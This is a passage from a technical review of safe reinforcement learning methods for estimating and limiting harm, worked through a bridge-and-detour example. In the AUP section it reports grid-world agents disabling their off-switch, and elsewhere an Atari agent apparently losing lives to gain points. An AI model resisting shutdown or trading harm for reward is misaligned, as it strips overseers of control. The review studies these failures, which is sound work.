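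Estimating harm for the current task policy is also difficult because the policy changes throughout training. SQRL learns from stored experience, some of which comes from the nearly random policies of early training. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a cautious action can then look unsafe because a reckless one followed it. They therefore estimate harm for a filtered policy, which is the task policy without the actions whose harm value exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and no discounting, the filtered policy always takes the detour at the fork, so walking to the fork has a value of 0 instead of 0.05. They also train the harm value on a small store of recent trips.

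Their code departs from this in one respect, drawing the next action from the unfiltered policy when it calculates the update target. They say they did this because the harm value was too pessimistic at the start of training, so the filter rejected most safe actions. Their safety proof assumes an exact harm value for the filtered policy, so it doesn't strictly apply to the version they ran.

Recovery RL estimates harm for the task policy and the recovery policy acting together. If the recovery policy reliably brings the agent back from a ledge, the ledge gets a low harm value. That value would be too low for the task policy acting alone, so an engineer who switches off the recovery policy after training can no longer rely on the value.

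### Values of states and values of actions

An agent could also learn one harm value per state, V_risk(s), which averages over the actions its policy might take there. If the agent takes each route half the time, the fork has a value of 0.05, which doesn't show that all the danger is on one route. To compare the routes from the fork, the agent needs a model of where each one leads. Without a model, it sees the higher value of 0.10 only after stepping onto the bridge. With action values, it can compare 0.10 with 0 while it is still at the fork.

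Thananjeyan and colleagues considered a simpler version of Recovery RL that uses state values. They kept action values because these let the agent replace an unsafe action before it reaches an unsafe state. Their maps show that, directly above a wall, moving down has a higher harm value than moving up.

Action values require more data because the agent has to learn one for every action in every state. A robot arm with continuous controls will have tried only a tiny fraction of its possible movements in any position. For the rest, the neural network extrapolates from movements that look similar, and its errors can be large.

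### Where the first examples of harm come from

If the agent's harm values start at zero, they stay at zero until it has an example with c = 1, because the update has no harm signal to pass back.

The agent can get its first examples from its own early accidents, but about 12% of agents would cross the bridge twenty times without falling and still have a harm value of 0. Harm values also spread slowly to earlier states. Suppose the agent updates each state once per trip, in order, with a learning rate of 1, and the failed state has a fixed value of 1. The first accident then changes only the value of the state just before it, and the value three steps back doesn't change until the third accident. An agent that stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly can update the earlier states without further accidents.

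Recovery RL starts from recorded data that contain deliberate accidents. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In one of these tasks, 455 of the 8,000 recorded steps contained a collision. In another task, a robot arm has to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. They used a simple controller to guide the gripper to the block and added random noise near it to make accidents more likely. In this task, 363 of the 20,000 steps contained a violation.

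Recovery RL did much worse on the block task without first training on recorded data. Keeping this training but not updating the harm value and recovery policy during the task hurt performance much less. Performance stayed good with only 1,000 recorded steps but got worse with fewer. If violations were as frequent in those 1,000 steps as in the full set, only about 18 of the steps contained one.

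Like ActSafe's unconstrained first phase, this preparation can itself cause harm. For an experiment on a real surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps, including 649 with a violation, before the robot began to learn its task. Their counts of violations during learning exclude these 649. The violation labels were themselves estimates from a separate neural network, which used the robot's readings and joint positions to estimate whether the robot had hit an obstacle.

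SQRL gets its first examples from an easier version of the task. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. Falling over is a failure at either speed, so the harm value can carry over while the reward changes. In another experiment, a robot hand first learned to give a cube a quarter turn, and later had to turn it by an additional eighth. While practising on the easier task, the agent prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because it learns most from these about where the boundary lies.

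The safety proof for SQRL assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent meets later. A robot that walks faster than it did in practice will probably reach new postures, and its harm values for those postures are extrapolations. Srinivasan and colleagues list handling such unfamiliar cases as future work.

They also suggest practising in simulation, moving the robot slowly, or having a person present. They ran all their experiments in simulation, and in one they raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25% between practice and the real task. A physical robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, most of them unmeasured, so this is only a mild test of whether harm values learned in simulation would still work on a physical robot.

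When a person stops the robot just before it falls, the agent loses an example of a fall to learn from. If the trip ends there with c = 0, the agent learns that the last action was safe. The designer therefore has to set c = 1 whenever the person steps in. The harm value then predicts interventions instead of falls, and it will overestimate the danger of the bridge if a nervous supervisor often steps in when the robot would not have fallen.

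### Keeping a separate memory of catastrophes

An agent can lose what it has learned about harm, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the agent keeps its values in a table, the bridge's value doesn't change while the agent avoids the bridge. But a neural network calculates all its values from shared weights, so training on one state can change the values of others. Once the agent has learned to take the detour, it records only detour trips, and these eventually replace the records of falls in its limited memory. If the bridge's reward value then drifts upward, the agent has no examples left to correct it.

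Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe a cycle in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, stops encountering it, forgets the danger and repeats the catastrophe. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks trained by Q-learning. In one of their test problems, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill gets more reward at greater heights but falls off the edge if it goes too far. The best policy is to go up when below a certain height and down when above it. A DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always going up. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty has no effect once the stored experience no longer contains falls.

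Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model and two stores of past states. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of the same trip into a safe store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep every danger state permanently. The fear model trains on equal numbers from the two stores, with label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The DQN then trains towards the target

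y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor here.

F is a danger classifier, not a full harm value. It predicts danger only within a fixed number of steps and does not pass predictions back from one state to the previous one. Its output isn't a true probability of catastrophe, because half of its training examples are dangerous however rare danger actually is. If one state in a hundred is dangerous and F can't distinguish it from the others, F outputs 0.5 rather than 0.01. The agent also subtracts this output from its reward, so it stores catastrophes separately but still chooses actions using a single value that combines reward and danger.

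With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN eventually failed at a constant rate, while intrinsic fear did far better. But the fear radius had to be large enough. With a short radius, some runs lasted millions of steps while others ended in many failures. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last 5 moves, too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20. A harm value with a small discount factor would give a similarly late warning.

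They also tested agents on three Atari games, using a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5 and labelling every lost life as a catastrophe. The intrinsic-fear agents scored higher than ordinary DQNs in all three. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN scored no points over a few thousand episodes, while the intrinsic-fear agent learned to play. In Asteroids, the intrinsic-fear agent also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest it lost them at about the same rate as the ordinary agent. The method combines reward and harm in a single sum, so an agent can accept more harm in exchange for enough reward. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a way to do this in Seaquest, losing lives to gain points.

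It is unclear how much of the gain comes from memory. In the two simple problems, Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, which should have been enough if forgetting were the only problem. This version did no better than the ordinary DQN. They conclude that the agent needs the wider danger zone before the catastrophe, so the earlier warning probably explains part of the improvement.

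The penalty can also reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, Lipton and colleagues prove that an exact fear model with fear factor λ lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005 for a fear factor of 0.5, but could be as much as 0.4 for the factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, a game where the highest rewards lie next to the edge.

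### When nobody has labelled the harm

Intrinsic fear, SQRL and Recovery RL all need someone who can recognise a failure, at least after the event. If the robot on the detour knocks over a vase that the designer never thought about, c stays at 0. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) for such cases. The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and learns how well it could pursue each of them. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these prospects compared with doing nothing:

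PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i is the action value for auxiliary goal i, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, because broken equipment or a blocked path makes many different goals harder to reach.

Suppose the robot on the bridge can pursue its auxiliary goals equally well from anywhere, including after it arrives, but cannot pursue them after a fall. Taking the last step then lowers the value of every auxiliary goal by 10% compared with standing still. PENALTY/SCALE is therefore 0.1, and with λ = 20 the agent loses 2 points. A fall penalty of 20 would subtract the same amount on average, but someone would have to label the fall as harm.

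AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could increase that ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested this case in one of five small grid worlds, each with a different harmful side effect to avoid. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model for planning nine steps ahead, AUP avoided the side effect in all five. A version that penalised only decreases disabled the off-switch. Ordinary Q-learning pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled the off-switch.

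Without the planning model, AUP also failed the off-switch test, because shutdown came two steps after the decision and comparing single actions captured too little of the difference. The weight λ can also be too high. In most of these grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and incurs the full penalty λ. The agent therefore never finished its task when λ was above 1. The bridge example would have the same problem if arrival ended the trip, because arriving and falling would then incur the same penalty.

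Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of much larger grid worlds in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect the reward. With just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, AUP did less damage than PPO, a standard algorithm, did when trained on the task reward alone.

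| SafeLife task | Side effects of AUP, relative to PPO | Reward of AUP, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |

A cruder method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward in all four. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned nothing.

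Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP needs the optimal values of its auxiliary goals, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. AUP's timing is also a problem for safe exploration. In most of the SafeLife tasks, the penalty began to apply only after the agent had explored at random for 100,000 steps and then learned its auxiliary value for another million. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

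## Allowing for errors in the harm value

The bridge fails on one crossing in ten, but an agent has to estimate that risk from its own crossings. After ten crossings, 35% of agents (0.9¹⁰) have not fallen. If such an agent divides falls by crossings, its harm value for the bridge is 0, the same as for the detour.

A more careful agent would use the highest risk that is still plausible. If the bridge fails with probability p, the chance of n safe crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

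p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten safe crossings the bound is 0.26. It drops below a threshold of 0.05 only after 59 crossings without a fall. The chance of 59 safe crossings in a row on the actual bridge is 0.2%, so the agent would almost never judge the bridge safe by mistake.

However, a hard gate prevents the test. Before the first crossing, the upper bound is 1, so the gate blocks the bridge, the agent collects no data about it, and the bound stays at 1. Even a repaired bridge that never fails would stay blocked, so the trade-off between safety and efficiency also applies to collecting data.

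With a budget on expected falls, like the one in SWEET, the agent can still cross occasionally, and more often as the bound drops. With a budget of 0.05 falls per trip, it would need about 215 trips on average to make the 59 crossings on a repaired bridge.

Overestimates of the risk also last longer than underestimates. An agent that underestimates the risk keeps crossing and eventually learns better by falling, whereas one that overestimates it stops crossing and never finds out. Suppose the bridge fails only once in 100 crossings, well below the threshold of 0.05, and the agent estimates the risk as falls divided by crossings. If the agent falls within its first 19 crossings, as 17% of agents do, its estimate exceeds the threshold and the gate closes permanently.

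An agent is more likely to underestimate the harm of its chosen action when it has many actions to choose from. Suppose it has crossed ten bridges ten times each, and each bridge fails 10% of the time. The chance that at least one bridge has never failed during those crossings is 98.6%, so an agent that picks the bridge with the fewest failures will nearly always estimate that bridge's risk as zero. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes the same bias in deep reinforcement learning, where a policy that seeks high reward and low harm favours actions whose harm the network has underestimated.

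### Pushing the estimates up

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the harm value to err on the high side. Their network minimises

α (E_data[Q_risk(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_risk(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q_risk(s, a) − y)²]

E_data averages over the recorded actions, and E_policy averages over the actions that the current policy would take in the same states. The squared part is the ordinary harm-value update with target y. The part weighted by α raises the harm value of actions that the policy favours and lowers that of recorded actions. The two effects cancel for an action that the policy chooses exactly as often as it appears in the records.

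If the agent keeps a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q_risk(s, a) = y + α (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and β is the action's share of the records. Suppose the policy takes the bridge half the time, but crossings make up only 10% of the records at the fork. With α = 0.05, the bridge's harm value rises by 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2, from 0.10 to 0.30. The detour's value drops slightly below zero. With α = 0.5, the weight in the experiments, the bridge's value would pass 1, where Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap it. They also tried weights of 0.05 and 5 and found nearly the same performance.

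The correction depends on the proportion of times each route is chosen in the policy and in the records, regardless of how many records there are. If both split evenly between the routes, the bridge gets no correction, whether the agent has crossed it ten times or ten thousand. An agent with ten lucky crossings would keep a harm value of 0 for the bridge until its policy shifted towards the bridge faster than its records did. A neural network may behave differently because its actions share weights.

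The term raises harm estimates in practice. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned harm values with the true ones on a simple system with no randomness. The conservative network overestimated harm as intended, though the size of the error appeared to vary with the slope of the true safety value.

### What the failure bound assumes

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that the agent fails in an episode after each policy update. With high probability,

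P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate the designer permits, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the network's average overestimate of the extra harm of the policy's actions. The constant δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and ε_C is the largest expected change in harm that the new policy causes in any state. More overestimation and smaller updates both lower the bound.

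However, the bound is too loose to be informative at the settings used in the experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The only general limit on ε_C is 2, which makes the last term about 2,800, while a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel that term, the overestimate Δ would have to be about 28, but the harm value itself cannot exceed 1.

The proof also holds only if every action the agent takes has a harm value below a threshold of (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate). With a permitted failure rate, χ, of 0.03, this threshold is at most 0.0003, and it is negative when the agent has recently failed more often than permitted. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest harm value, even if it is above the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, when the network's errors are largest.

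Their experiments are the main early evidence that overestimating harm helps. They used five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared their method with CPO, plain TRPO, TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a method that uses 20 harm networks. On the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

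The conservative agent had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the 20-network method also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran each method four times and present the results as curves, without a table. Stricter limits on the failure rate reduced failures and slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agent had "quite a few failures", and the failure rate dropped below its limit only after about 500 episodes. In the car task, 1,000 recorded steps with positions labelled safe or unsafe lowered the failure rate further.

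### Disagreement and tails

An ensemble is a set of networks that estimate the same quantity from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to differ more where they have less data, so an agent can allow for errors by adding a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation to their average. If three networks estimate the bridge's risk at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Adding two standard deviations gives 0.18.

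Disagreement is a good measure of ignorance only if the networks are really different. After training on the same ten safe crossings, all three may estimate a risk of 0 and no longer disagree.

A distributional harm value instead accounts for chance by predicting the whole range of possible future harm, usually as a list of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent moves its estimate up by a step proportional to τ when the observed harm is higher, and down by a step proportional to 1 − τ when it is lower. For the 95% quantile on the bridge, the average upward push is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the average downward push is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the estimate rises to 1. For the 85% quantile, the pushes are 0.085 and 0.135, so the estimate falls to 0.

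The agent then averages the highest quantiles, which gives the CVaR of the harm. Averaging over the worst 20% of crossings raises the bridge's harm value to 0.5, while the detour's stays at 0. The bridge's value rises only if the agent has seen a fall, because after ten safe crossings all the quantiles are 0. Estimates of rare outcomes are also easily thrown off because they rest on little data. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), adding noise to the harm network's weights during training made its tail estimates inaccurate and led to constraint violations.

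According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), separate methods by Kim and Oh and by Yang and colleagues that limited the CVaR of cost had fewer violations than methods that limited the average. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) combined a distributional harm value with a conservative term and had the agent pick the least harmful of several proposed actions.

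A newer test gave much worse results. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the harm in the worst ten. On three navigation tasks with a harm limit of 25 per episode, five standard algorithms averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit in their worst ten episodes. On one task, CPO's average harm was 19, within the limit, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139.

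Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail on two of these navigation tasks, using 38 single runs of four kinds of stricter method. One kind had a harm value with 32 quantiles and penalised the predicted tail of each action. As the penalty grew, the reward fell to nearly zero, but the tail stayed far above the budget. On tasks where robots had to run below a speed limit, their tail-based method kept the worst episodes within the budget in every run on three of four robots. A version that used the average harm also succeeded on the two robots where they tested it, so the success did not depend on the tail estimate. They suggest that an algorithm can control the tail only where the agent can often act safely and still earn a high reward. Their evidence doesn't rule out other differences between running and navigation as the cause.

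### When caution flattens the harm value

Overestimating harm everywhere can block every route or hide which one is safer. If an agent adds 0.2 to the harm values of both routes, the bridge is still 0.10 worse than the detour, but both routes now exceed a threshold of 0.05 and a hard gate blocks them. If it adds 1 and caps the values at 1, both values become 1 and the agent can no longer tell which route is safer. A robot with continuous controls needs such differences even more, because its policy improves by following the slope of the harm value, which is how much the predicted harm changes if the robot steers slightly to one side. Where the harm value is flat, the slope is zero and gives the policy no direction for improvement.

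Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative harm values often become inflated or flat in this way. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) varies the amount of caution from one recorded step to the next. It first scores how uncertain the network is:

u(s, a) = g(s, a)ᵀ (Σ g_i g_iᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g(s, a)

The vector g(s, a) is the gradient of the harm value with respect to the network's weights. The sum runs over a batch of recorded steps, and δ is now a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if few steps in the batch would change the same weights. The weight on caution is then

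w(s, a) = log(1 + u(s, a)) × (1 + 1[Q_risk(s, a) > batch average])

where the bracket equals 1 if the harm value is above average and 0 otherwise. Caution therefore counts double for steps that look more harmful than usual.

If the agent keeps one value per action, u is 1/(n + δ), where n is the number of times the action appears in the batch. With δ = 1, ten crossings and 90 detours, the bridge gets a weight of 2 × log(1 + 1/11) = 0.174, about 16 times the detour's weight of log(1 + 1/91) = 0.011. This weight shrinks as the number of crossings in the batch grows, unlike the term Bharadhwaj and colleagues use.

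The weight multiplies a penalty that compares the recorded action with random alternatives. As Bethell and colleagues print the formula, minimising the penalty raises the harm value of the recorded action and lowers those of the alternatives, so it gives no protection against actions the agent has never tried. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead lower the harm values of recorded actions. A second step, refinement, picks the most uncertain recorded actions and moves their harm values towards those of similar actions that the network is more confident about. This works if similar actions are about equally dangerous, but not if, for example, a broken bridge looks like a sound one.

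Bethell and colleagues compared USC with DDPG, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and with plain and conservative harm values. Each cell shows the average reward per episode, then the average cost.

| Task (cost limit) | DDPG | Plain harm value | Conservative harm value | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
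| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The abstract reports a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. This matches the comparison with DDPG on CarButton1, where USC reduced measured harm by 37%, from 9.50 to 6.01. But harm was lower still with a plain harm value (5.96) and a conservative one (5.57), and all of these results exceeded the limit of 5. USC did earn more reward on this task than the plain harm value, 6.38 against 5.12. It stayed within the harm limit on only two of the six tasks.

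Compared with the plain harm value, the conservative one had a lower cost on only two of the six tasks and a higher reward on four, so the table also doesn't fit the claim that conservative harm values lower costs by giving up reward. Without the refinement step, USC had a higher cost than the plain harm value on five of the six tasks, so it isn't clear that its weighting formula is responsible for its safety.

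The evidence for the loss of slope is better. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each learned harm map with the true one. The error in the slope was 0.58 for the plain harm value, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. Yet the conservative harm value had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe places. It could separate dangerous places from safe ones, but it was a poor guide to which way to steer.

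### Optimistic exploration within a cost limit

An agent can learn a policy that is cautious about harm and still explore boldly. Li, Kooij and Spaan's algorithm, COX-Q, collects data with one policy while learning another. The data-collecting policy shifts each action towards higher reward, using an optimistic estimate that adds a bonus where an ensemble of networks disagrees.

While the estimated harm is within the limit, the agent follows the slope of the reward alone. Above the limit, it combines the slopes of reward and harm, and removes any part of the shift that would raise harm or lower the reward. Suppose a robot on the bridge gains 3 points of reward for each unit of extra speed, and harm rises by 1 for each unit of extra speed or of steering towards the edge. Subtracting the harm slope from the reward slope, with equal weights, gives a shift of 2 units of extra speed and 1 unit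 of steering away from the edge, which still raises harm by 2 − 1 = 1. COX-Q changes this to 1.5 units of each, which leaves harm unchanged and still raises the reward.

The agent also limits the length of the shift:

step = min(largest allowed step, (limit − estimated cost) / rise in cost per unit of step)

If the harm limit is 0.05, the estimated harm is 0.02 and each unit of shift adds 0.01, the agent can shift its action by at most 3 units. If the harm is already above the limit and the shift would raise it, the agent doesn't shift its action. The largest allowed shift also shrinks when recent harm has been too high.

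For learning, COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its cost networks and discards the lowest ones. If the pool for the bridge contains nine zeros and a single 1, discarding five zeros raises the average from 0.10 to 0.20. Li and colleagues found that discarding too many quantiles can hinder learning on navigation tasks, where costs are rare, so for those tasks they kept all the quantiles and used an upper estimate of the tail.

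On running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept harm during data collection near or below the allowed level, while every competing method that learned from stored data exceeded that level on at least one robot. On navigation tasks, the networks underestimated harm early in training, and the agent exceeded the allowed level. How the agent explored made little difference on these tasks, because reward and harm conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues conclude that when harm is rare, the main bottleneck is underestimated harm rather than exploration.

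They also trained simulated cars in traffic, with one run per method. CAL uses a conservative estimate of harm and doesn't explore optimistically. ORAC explores optimistically without COX-Q's controls on harm, and here used the same harm estimates as COX-Q. Training accidents include collisions and leaving the road, while the test figures are collisions in 2,000 trips.

| Scenario | Training accidents: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Test collisions: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
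|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q had 57% fewer training accidents than ORAC but 16% more than CAL. Its finished policies had 46% fewer collisions than CAL's. If only the total number of accidents mattered, the finished policy would make up for COX-Q's 624 extra training accidents after roughly 33,000 trips. When a car learns on real roads, those extra accidents happen before the finished policy can prevent any, and they involve other people, so CAL's more cautious exploration might still be the better choice.

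### Errors that reward and harm estimates share

All the methods so far treat errors in the harm value separately from errors in the reward value. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) has each network in an ensemble estimate both values, and measures how the two estimates vary together. If the networks that predict less safety also tend to predict more reward, an agent that takes a low estimate of both safety and reward assumes a combination that almost none of the networks predicts, and learns more slowly than it needs to.

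COP-Q takes a low estimate of safety first and adjusts the reward estimate to match. For the walking tasks below, higher safety values are better, and the two estimates are

safety = μ_s − β σ_s/√2

reward = μ_r − β σ_r (ρ + √(1 − ρ²))/√2

Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations across the networks, β sets the degree of caution, and ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. With ρ = 0, the agent lowers both estimates by the same number of standard deviations. With ρ = −0.41, the average correlation for a simulated humanoid robot, it lowers the reward estimate by half as much and the safety estimate by the same amount as before.

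After training ten agents per method, Li and colleagues counted falls in 1,000 test episodes.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of each value, joint networks | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Low estimate of each value, separate networks | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Low estimate of the sum | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

In the humanoid comparison, the other agents fell in more than 90% of episodes, so they had barely learned to walk, and the result reflects learning speed at least as much as caution. On navigation tasks with a cost limit, COP-Q stayed below or close to the limit and earned much more reward than CAL, which incurred almost no cost but reached few goals.

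In the walking tasks, the "safety" value included the robot's forward speed as well as falls. Li and colleagues combined the two partly because falls are rare, so a signal for falls alone is nearly always the same. The networks then hardly differ, and the agent can't estimate the correlation reliably. When they used falls alone, COP-Q was no safer than separate networks, and its training became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. A designer who records only falls from the bridge would have the same kind of signal.

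## Blending reward and harm values into one preference

An agent that has estimated reward and harm separately still needs a single ranking of its actions. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum. With a harm weight w between 0 and 1, the agent's preference for action a is

preference(a) = (1 − w) Q_reward(a) − w Q_harm(a)

At the fork, the reward values without a fall penalty are 8 for the bridge and 5 for the detour. If a fall counts as 20 points of harm, the harm values are 0.10 × 20 = 2 for the bridge and 0 for the detour. The preferences are then 8 − 10w for the bridge and 5 − 5w for the detour.

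| Harm weight w | Bridge | Detour | Equivalent fall penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 80 |

The preferred route changes at a weight of w = 0.6. Dividing both preferences by 1 − w doesn't change their order, so the blend ranks the routes exactly as a single value with a fall penalty of 20w/(1 − w) would. At w = 0.6 that penalty is 30, the same penalty at which the choice changed before.

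This holds in any problem where both values are correct and describe the same policy, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. A fixed linear blend of such values is therefore only a rescaled version of a single value with a harm penalty. Under softmax, however, the rescaling changes how often the agent picks each action. With w = 0.8, the detour leads by 1 point, so at a temperature of 1 the agent takes the bridge on 27% of trips. With a single value and a penalty of 80, the detour leads by 5 points and the agent takes the bridge on 0.7% of trips.

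The right weight also depends on the rewards. If the designer doubles the penalty for each step to 1 point, the reward values become 7 and 0, and the agent's choice changes only at w = 0.78. Some weights that previously kept the agent off the bridge would now make it cross, although the bridge is just as dangerous.

### What separate learning can change

The equivalence no longer holds once the agent learns the two values in different ways. For example, the harm value could have a learning rate of 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, so that it rises quickly after a fall and drops slowly after safe crossings. At the last step of the bridge, a fall would then raise a harm value of 2 to 3.8, and it would take about 64 safe crossings to bring it back to 2. With a rate of 0.1 in both directions, it would take about six.

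The longer memory makes the estimate less accurate. With these two rates, the harm value settles around 10.5 instead of 2, so the agent behaves as if the penalty for a fall were about 105 points. The designer has made the agent much more cautious without changing the penalty, and may not notice.

Separate values also let the agent store each quantity on a suitable scale. A logarithmic scale can't represent negative numbers, so the Log Q-learning algorithm splits the reward into two channels and subtracts one from the other. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generalises this to any number of channels, each with its own scale.

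Finally, someone can change the weights without retraining the agent. This works perfectly at the fork, because the agent has no choices left after picking a route, but it can go wrong earlier in the trip. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which uses separate values to diagnose what drives an agent's decisions, warns that such values describe only the policy the agent has learned. They don't show what would happen after the agent adapted to new weights.

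Suppose the agent has always taken the bridge. One step before the fork, walking on has a reward value of 7.5 and a harm value of 2. If the designer triples the importance of falls, the blend gives 7.5 − 3 × 2 = 1.5. But an agent that adapted would take the detour and earn 4.5. Until the original agent relearns, it would choose any alternative worth more than 1.5 over walking to the fork.

### MaxPain and the worst case

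MaxPain uses different update rules for reward and harm. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, start from the observation that best-case predictions, as in Q-learning, don't always lead to the safest behaviour. Their agent therefore learns the best case for reward and the worst case for pain. The reward value uses the ordinary Q-learning update. The harm value uses the same update with pain, written as a positive number h, in place of reward:

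δ_harm = h + γ max Q_harm(s′, a′) − Q_harm(s, a)

Because of the maximum, this is the harm value of the most harmful policy. MaxPain then scales the two values, subtracts harm from reward, and uses the result to choose actions. Elfwing and Seymour report safer early exploration in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill.

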